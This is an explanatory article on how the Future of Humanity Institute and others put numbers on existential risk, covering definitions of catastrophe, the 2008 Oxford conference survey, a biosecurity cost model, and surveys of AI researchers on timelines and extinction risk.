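# How the Future of Humanity Institute Put Numbers on Existential Risk

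## What the estimates measure and where the practice began

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024. Its staff worked on subjects as varied as extraterrestrial intelligence and the ethics of human enhancement, but throughout the institute's history they studied how likely humanity is to lose its future and what would cause that loss. Several of them gave numerical estimates.

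Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI with a grant that could pay a few people for three years. He told Asterisk, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wanted people willing to work where "there is not yet a very clear methodology". He and Anders Sandberg, one of the earliest hires, ran a survey at a 2008 conference in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Stuart Armstrong arrived in 2011 to work on AI safety and later co-wrote a report with probabilities for threats from asteroids to AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to set an upper bound on the risk from nature. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. Sandberg's account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024),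 which he warns is not unbiased, describes an administrative end in which Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Much confusion about the numbers comes from the word "risk", which can refer to any of three outcomes.

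Human extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid several kilometres across might cause it.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through an outcome that people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never returns. It also describes a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. An existential risk is a risk of any such catastrophe.

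A global catastrophe does serious harm across the world, but humanity may recover from it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk, gives the example of a world war fought with conventional weapons. Bostrom counts even a decade-long "Nazi-style Reich" as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one because, though horrible, it would end.

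So the same world can have three different risk figures. In an invented example, the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 20%, the chance of one from which humanity never recovers is 5%, and the chance that everybody dies is 2%. One newspaper could report a risk of 20% and another a risk of 2%, and both would be right. The three outcomes are nearly, but not perfectly, nested. Greaves points out that *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without a catastrophe if it gave way to successors with the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter.

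In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom justifies drawing the line at permanence with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between the first two. Parfit thought it was between the second and the third, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only a war that kills everyone would lose all of that time. Readers who care mainly about people now alive will find the global catastrophe figure more useful.

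Permanence also makes the middle category hard to observe, while extinction at least has a clear definition. Greaves notes that people living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last, so they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

### A probability for something that happens at most once

An estimate of the chance of human extinction is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know. Anyone can check a forecaster's 10% chance of rain by collecting the days with that forecast and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but there is no comparable set of cases for human extinction.

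Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Before it, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so in one sense the risk was always zero. But the people deciding whether to go ahead had only the knowledge of the time, which left some chance of disaster. His later paper uses a more everyday example, a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters when deciding whether to walk in. A risk estimate can therefore change overnight even if nothing has changed except what people know.

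Some estimates are still better than others. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, and a real person's confidence can be far from that. Published estimates reflect the confidence of particular people, who may have overlooked something, so a careful estimate has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and where there is a mistake the real chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

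Such estimates can hardly be checked against events either. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that betting odds can illustrate the idea of a best current estimate, but adds that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting. Human survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely under a forecast of 1% extinction risk as under a forecast of 50%, and only slightly more likely under a forecast of 1% than under one of 10%.

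### What an estimate has to fix

An estimate such as "the risk is 10%" needs to specify an outcome, for the reasons above, and a period, because a 10% chance by 2100 is far more alarming than a 10% chance over the next thousand years.

Whoever gives an estimate must also say whether it accounts for what people will do to prevent the disaster, which is the detail most easily left out. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, and governments are certain to launch a deflection mission with a 90% chance of success. A business-as-usual estimate, which assumes that people keep giving the risk about as little attention as they do now, is 10%. An all-things-considered estimate, which includes the effect of the efforts people will make, is 1%. The lower estimate is not a reason to cancel the mission, because cancelling it would raise the risk back to 10%.

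### Yearly risk and century risk

Estimates also come in different units of time, and a little arithmetic converts them. To survive a century, humanity must survive each of its hundred years. If the risk in each year is *r*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through all hundred is that number multiplied by itself a hundred times:

century risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰

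The best-known use of such a yearly figure is in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of about 9.5%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10%. The gap grows quickly as the yearly risk rises. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63%, while adding would give 100%. By the same formula, Ord's one in six over a century is about 0.18% a year.

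Stern's 0.1% was a modelling assumption. Economists who compare costs now with benefits later apply a discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. Stern did not accept impatience alone as a reason to discount the future, but he accepted that a benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it, and he used the 0.1% to account for that possibility. With this discount alone, a benefit a hundred years away keeps about nine tenths of its weight. The researcher Michael Aird left the figure out of the public database of existential risk estimates he compiled in 2020 because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

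In 2013 Bostrom wrote that figures of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the issue. His footnote to that passage cites the median from the 2008 survey and Stern's 9.5%. He warns that the survey's respondents may not represent experts more widely. But both numbers are for extinction, which is a narrower category than existential risk, and Stern's was not a forecast.

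The conversion has its own weakness because it treats every year as equally dangerous. A constant risk of 0.1% a year for 10,000 years would leave humanity about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. A constant rate also doesn't fit dangers that depend on future inventions, and Bostrom thought that most of the really big risks lay many years ahead. For such risks, the yearly figure is only an average. A century with fifty safe years followed by a single 17% risk has about the same total risk as a century with a steady 0.18% a year.

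### The figures before FHI

People were putting odds on the end of the world well before 2005. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That estimate was for war, which is not the same as extinction and is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Three later authors came closer to the question FHI would take up.

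In *The end is nigh*, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie (1996) estimated the probability of human extinction within five hundred years. He surveyed nuclear and biological weapons, ozone loss, runaway warming, physics experiments and machines that might replace people, and arrived at a "guesstimate" of 5%. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly one in ten of the humans ever born is alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people living now hold a fairly ordinary place in human history. If it goes on to fill the galaxy, they belong to a tiny early group, perhaps fewer than one in ten million of all humans. Evidence supports whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising, so being alive now counts in favour of an early end.

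Leslie's move from 5% to 40% means treating one's own place in history as about 13 times likelier if the end is near than if it is not. His milder illustration, in which one human in 10,000 lives at a time like ours, implies a factor of about a thousand, which would have raised his 5% to 98%. He stopped far below that, so the 40% reflects a good deal of judgment as well as the formula. His book *The End of the World*, due out the following month, gave a slightly more optimistic estimate. A Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later*, quotes him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30% or more.

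Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, estimated the chance of a different outcome. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. Tickell quotes and doubts that sentence in the review *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Another review, The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, treated the figure as largely a guess. Rees did not really disagree. When the interviewer in Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny* asked for the basis of the calculation, he replied that "we can't really calculate it", and spoke of at least a 50% risk of a very severe setback to civilisation. Humanity might recover from a setback, but *The Economist* (2019) described his 2003 figure as a risk of about 50% of human extinction by 2100, a far worse outcome.

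Bostrom's own first figure also predates the institute. He was at Yale when *Existential Risks* appeared in March 2002. In it he gave his subjective opinion that putting the probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He based this on a survey of particular dangers and on some indirect arguments, which he said he had no room to elaborate. Among the ways for intelligent life to end suddenly, he tentatively ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most probable, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and a badly programmed superintelligence.

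The outcome is broad enough to include futures in which human life continues but never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings. Many readers would not consider that a disaster. The 2002 passage also gives no time period. Bostrom (2009), in *The future of humanity*, restated the claim as one about "this century", which makes it much stronger.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Stated risk | Same yearly rate over 100 years |
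|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, article | Human extinction | 500 years | 40% | 9.7% |
| Leslie, book | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | 6.9% or more |
| Rees, book | End of present civilisation | 2003 to 2100 | 50% or more | 51% or more |
| Bostrom | Existential catastrophe | None given | 25% or more | Cannot be worked out |
| Stern Review | Human extinction | Each year | 0.1%, assumed | 9.5% |

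Estimates for different periods can be converted to a common one, but no formula turns the probability that civilisation will end into the probability that humans will go extinct. Mixing different outcomes raises the average in Aird's database. Its eight total-risk estimates that can be converted to a rate per century have a mean of 18.2%, which drops to 13.5% without the figure from Rees, who was not estimating extinction or existential catastrophe. Aird warns that most entries do not measure exactly the same thing, and that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

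Bostrom conceded that publication bias might explain these alarming opinions, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still found it unsettling that those who had done the research seemed to agree.

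## The 2008 conference survey

Leslie, Rees and Bostrom each arrived at their odds alone, but in July 2008 FHI surveyed the participants at a conference. Other researchers later cited the median answer of 19%, and two of them used other medians from the survey to work out what preventing extinction would cost.

### The conference

The Global Catastrophic Risks conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Bioethicist and conference speaker James Hughes writes in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) that Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković organised it to bring together contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays the two had just edited.

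The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) describes talks by some two dozen people. Joseph Cirincione covered nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman covered nuclear terrorism. Other talks dealt with asteroids, comets, exploding stars, the 1918 influenza, biotechnology, climate change, insurance and social collapse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the only talk devoted to AI. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave the only one on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. Most speakers therefore had no special knowledge of the two technologies that would rank highest in the survey.

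Ronald Bailey covered the conference for the magazine *Reason*, and FHI paid his travel expenses. His article, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, describes a small audience on the opening evening and reports Bostrom's view that the biggest risks come from human beings. After the conference, Sandberg summarized it on his blog in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). He listed the top existential concerns as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody has thought of yet. He wrote that nobody took physics disasters seriously and that practically every disagreement was about a probability of some kind.

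### The questionnaire and the medians

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes an informal questionnaire given to the conference participants. For each of eight causes, participants gave their best guess at the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction before 2100. They also estimated the overall chance of extinction, and could add other risks and advice for policymakers.

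The first three columns of figures below are the published medians. The last column divides the extinction median by the billion-dead median.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
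| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% | – |

The survey did not count deaths the same way in every row. For wars, participants estimated the total killed in all wars up to 2100, so many small wars could together reach a million deaths. For pandemics, they estimated the deaths from only the biggest one.

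Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered, though their appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots. They left out non-responses, and they warn that some blanks may have meant a probability of zero. Suppose five people answer a question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four leave it blank. The median of the five answers is 5%, but if all four blanks meant zero, the true median is 1%. Counting such blanks as zeros could only lower the published figures, and nobody can work out by how much without knowing how many blanks there were.

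### Adding up the causes

The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%. Simple addition counts some futures twice, because two of the causes might each have been enough to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, they combine in the same way as yearly risks:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%

The causes are not independent, and some overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear war, and leaving out the nuclear row lowers the combined figure to 15.6%. A war could also involve nanotechnology weapons or an engineered pathogen, so the same deaths would belong in two rows. Oddly, the median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons (5%) is higher than the median for extinction by all wars (4%). One person could consistently give both answers by picturing a terrorist group or a lone attacker using such weapons. The two medians could equally have come from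 different people.

The medians for individual risks need not add up to the median total, even if every participant's total is exactly the sum of that participant's own answers. The gap between 16.4% and 19% therefore can't be read as the participants' allowance for causes missing from the list, though some of them did have other causes in mind. The risks they wrote in included climate disasters, asteroid impacts, physics research and unspecified "other risks".

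The sum of the medians can be higher or lower than the median total, even when everyone's answers are consistent. If three people each give 9% to a different cause and zero to the other two, everyone's total is 9%, but the median for every cause is zero. If each person instead gives 6% to two of the three causes, and each leaves out a different one, the medians add up to 18%, while everyone's total is 12%. The closeness of 17.6% to 19% is therefore poor evidence that the participants were consistent. Averages would add up if everyone answered every question, but Sandberg and Bostrom published only medians.

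### From a billion deaths to extinction

The last column of the table is a rough measure of how likely each disaster is to kill everyone once it has killed a billion people. It is 1% for a natural pandemic, 10% for nuclear war, 20% for an engineered pandemic, 50% for nanotechnology weapons and 100% for superintelligent AI.

Taken at face value, the survey answers mean that participants thought people would usually survive even an enormous plague or nuclear war, but that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. One reason to expect this pattern is that a pathogen runs out of people it can reach and a nuclear arsenal runs out of warheads, while a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors. Yudkowsky presented AI in much this way. Bailey reports in *The End of Humanity*, published in Reason, that Yudkowsky told the audience there would be no final battle and nowhere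 to hide, and that humanity would get only one chance to build a friendly AI. Bailey also reports that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause extinction. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) describes a workshop held the day after the conference, where Potter called it implausible that terrorists could threaten human extinction by nuclear means in the near term.

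However, the talks on AI and nanotechnology came on the last day, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when participants filled in the form. The answers may therefore reflect what participants already believed.

The ratio is only a rough guide in any case, because the two medians may belong to different people. Three invented participants show how far off it can be:

| Participant | AI kills at least a billion | AI kills everyone | Participant's own ratio |
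|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| C | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 25% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths gives 100%, as in the real survey, but only A thinks that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone. Rounding makes the ratio less reliable still. People asked for small probabilities tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%, and someone who writes 5% in both columns may just mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about" both times. The exact 100% is therefore not very reliable, although the contrast between 1% for natural pandemics and 100% for AI is too large for rounding to explain.

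### Biases, and who came to the conference

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They named unpacking bias, the availability heuristic, and "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism" as likely sources of distortion.

Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge a category as more probable when its parts are spelled out. For example, people asked for the chance that a stranger will die of natural causes often give a lower number than the sum of their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. In the published table, the question about overall risk comes last. If participants also answered it last, after considering eight ways for humanity to die, the list may have raised their overall estimate. It may also have drawn attention away from risks that weren't on it. Climate change and asteroids had no rows of their own, although the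 conference included talks on both.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The conference supplied plenty of examples. Cirincione described how Russian officers in 1995 mistook a Norwegian rocket for an American attack and urged President Yeltsin to launch. A participant who had just heard that story might well give nuclear war a higher probability. Optimism and pessimism are simpler biases, since some people lean one way on every question. Hughes devoted his talk to both, along with fatalism and messianism.

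Sandberg warned more bluntly in his blog post that having people estimate likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". If participants did confuse probability with concern, some of the numbers in the table measure how much they cared about a danger.

Sandberg and Bostrom's list omits the self-selection of participants. People who attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes have usually already decided that the subject deserves their time, and people who think the risk is negligible mostly don't attend.

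A more recent event suggests how strong self-selection can be. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40 to 60% band before anyone had spoken. A similar question had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection accounts for only part of this gap, since Kestin and Soares note that their question asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and that AI had advanced in the meantime. After the event, the median rose to the 60 to 80% band, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. Newcomers to the topic moved most, and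 none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

The Oxford conference, by contrast, had no single thesis, and some speakers were reassuring. Napier thought an impact was unlikely to cause prompt extinction, and Ali Nouri argued that trends in biotechnology offered new opportunities for safeguards. An astronomer may also have attended out of professional interest in comets, without a strong opinion about humanity's future. So selection probably raised the 19% estimate, but the Harvard figures can't show by how much.

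In Aird's database of estimates, the survey nonetheless has a subjective quality weight of 10, compared with 3 for users of the forecasting website Metaculus and 1 for Ord's estimate of total risk. Aird does not explain the weights there, but the survey's is probably higher because more people were involved. Pooling many answers cancels out individual quirks but not a leaning that most participants shared, and these participants had also spent several days listening to the same talks.

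The conference questionnaire collected a single round of best guesses, although better methods were available. Many people from the conference attended the workshop the next day, where the recommendations to government included using prediction markets, expert analysis across disciplines, peer review and the Delphi method to estimate catastrophic risks. In the Delphi method, experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers.

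### What happened to nanotechnology

Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for the highest extinction median and had much higher medians than AI at both lower levels of severity. Treder and Phoenix had described desktop "nanofactories" that could turn simple raw materials into almost any product, including weapons far more powerful than today's. They worried that such weapons would give an advantage to whoever struck first, and Phoenix thought attack looked much easier than defence. Bailey wrote that the two expected the technology within a couple of decades. Some participants advised against funding emerging technologies such as nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

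Few later estimates cover nanotechnology. Aird's database has only four entries for it, and two of them are this survey's medians for weapons and accidents. The third is from Armstrong and Dennis Pamlin, who in 2015 put the chance that nanotechnology would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation within a hundred years at 0.01%. That is one five-hundredth of the survey's 5%, even though the survey asked only about extinction. The fourth, from Ord in 2020, has no separate figure for nanotechnology, which he included among "other anthropogenic risks" with a combined chance of about 2%.

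The estimate for AI did not fall as the one for nanotechnology did. Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI a range of 0 to 10%, and the survey's 5% is the midpoint. The survey's medians for the two risks were identical, so an outsider in 2008 could not have told from them which estimate would last. The nanotechnology estimate may have fallen because people learned more, since nanofactories have not appeared on anything like the expected schedule. The fall may also reflect a change in what the field found interesting. Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first in 2002, and the conference he organised gave it a lecture of its own, so the survey's high figure was hardly independent confirmation of his ranking.

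### From a best guess to a price

Nine years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the pandemic figures in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) to assess whether preventing human extinction by disease is a good use of a public health budget. Because no such extinction has ever happened, they estimated its probability in three ways.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" bases its first model on the survey. It uses the median estimates for extinction by a natural pandemic (0.05%) and by an engineered pandemic (2%) as the ends of a range, 0.0005 to 0.02 expected extinctions per century, without correcting for bias. The paper lists as an advantage that the survey estimated extinction risk directly, but calls the estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable", since nobody had adjusted for response bias or calibrated the participants beforehand. The low end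 of the range is an odd choice for a paper about bioweapons, because it is the participants' estimate for natural pandemics.

The second model starts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's assessment of the risks of research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accident in the United States starting a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research is American, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

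For the third model, they extrapolated from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, that factor is about three, which implies that about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that large has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

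To turn these probabilities into prices, they divided the cost of protection by the number of life-years it would save on average:

cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is $250 billion, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost of bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. *N* is the expected number of extinctions in that century. *L* is the number of life-years lost in an extinction, about 10¹⁶, based on a population of ten billion surviving for another 1.6 million years. *R* is the share of the risk that the spending would remove. The World Bank thought such spending would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would design it to defeat medicine. Using the survey's 2%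 for *N*, the cost is $250 billion divided by (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year.

| Model | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

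The survey's 2% is at least 140 times as high as any estimate from the other two models, and it isn't obvious which is right. The other models rest largely on past events and current research, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that the models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build. The survey participants could take that technology into account, but only by guessing. Ord's later figure for engineered pandemics, about one in thirty, is close to the survey's.

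If future generations count in full, the gap hardly affects the conclusion, because there are so many future lives that almost any probability of extinction leads to the same one. Even at $1,600 per life-year, preventing extinction is far cheaper than preventing small biological attacks, which costs at least $250,000 per life-year by the same method.

The choice of model matters much more for a government concerned mainly with people alive now. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated the calculation with discount rates of 1% and 5%, and compared the results with ordinary healthcare in rich countries, where spending less than $100,000 per year of healthy life is usually considered reasonable. Only the survey model gives a cost below that limit, and the other two exceed it even at a discount rate of 1%. The near-term case for the spending therefore depends entirely on an informal questionnaire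 answered by an unstated number of conference participants. They recommend more research into the risks before anyone allocates large sums "on the basis of unreliable evidence".

Aird's database later misstated one of their own estimates. In an entry whose source Aird notes he had not properly read, it gives their estimate of the yearly risk from a global pandemic as between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 100,000. The lower number is the yearly risk from the pathogen-research model, but the upper one is that model's risk for a whole century, which is a hundred times too high for a yearly figure.

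## Polls of AI researchers

Most speakers at the 2008 conference were not AI specialists, and FHI later put similar questions to people who knew the subject better. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom polled the Winter Intelligence Conference and got 35 replies. The median date given for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom thought such polls had reached only small samples of particular groups. They set out to learn when "the best experts" expected such machines and whether they thought the machines would be good for humanity.

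Computer scientists had disagreed for decades about the prospects and risks of machine intelligence. Donald Michie polled 67 of them in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

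### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

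Respondents then assumed that the machine would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
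| Artificial General Intelligence conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

More than two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. People from the general-intelligence conferences gave 42% of the replies, and they expected human-level AI soonest and were the most worried about it. Among the 55 respondents from the two groups not drawn from these conferences, the average probability given to existential catastrophe was about 7%. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, although they also write that most people at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work. A better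 explanation may be that those people were already committed to the idea that general AI was worth pursuing.

The 18% assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives and has no deadline, so it is also not an estimate of the risk this century. Estimating the risk by 2100 would require the probability that such intelligence arrives by then and an estimate of how soon afterwards a catastrophe would follow.

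Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longstanding critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If other sceptics also declined, the replies would lean towards early dates. Müller and Bostrom tested this by pressing 28 non-respondents by personal email, and three responded. Their dates did not suggest that non-respondents expected later arrival, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three people are too few to settle the matter. They say they aimed to gauge perceptions, and do not offer the results as well-founded predictions.

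### A defined population

The next survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), corrected the most serious sampling problem by contacting everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, whatever their interest in the long-run future. Three of its five authors, Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, were affiliated with FHI. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied, or 21%.

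They also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which now required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents as a group gave this a 10% chance of happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

That date comes from an average of fitted curves rather than the median of the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in ten years, 50% in thirty and 90% in eighty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting and averaging both involve judgment, so the published dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

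The question about long-run outcomes kept its five options, but the worst was now "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability given to that outcome was 5%, against 20% for an extremely good one. The 5% is not directly comparable with the earlier 18%, which was a mean. Ord later drew on this survey when he estimated the risk from AI.

### All tasks and all jobs

Some of the 2016 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about the same future, but the answer was 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks.

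The gap is hard to defend, since a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Respondents even expected it to take longer to automate their own profession than to automate every task. Their median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs reappeared each time the surveyors repeated the questions. In 2022 the forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do all tasks by 2060 and all jobs by 2164. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know the cause, but they list possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The question about jobs came after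 respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may also have answered about when employers would actually replace workers, although the question asked only about feasibility.

A smaller change of wording also shifted the dates. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the surveyors combined the two with equal weight.

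Any single forecast date therefore deserves little trust. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed almost the same. The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

### Four wordings of the worst outcome

By 2023 AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that Grace leads, was running the surveys. That October it contacted researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. It asked every respondent the question about long-run outcomes, and nearly all of them also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

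| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

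Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. The medians for the three questions are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the surveyors assigned the questions at random, and groups that large should have similar views. The median was probably higher for loss of control because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

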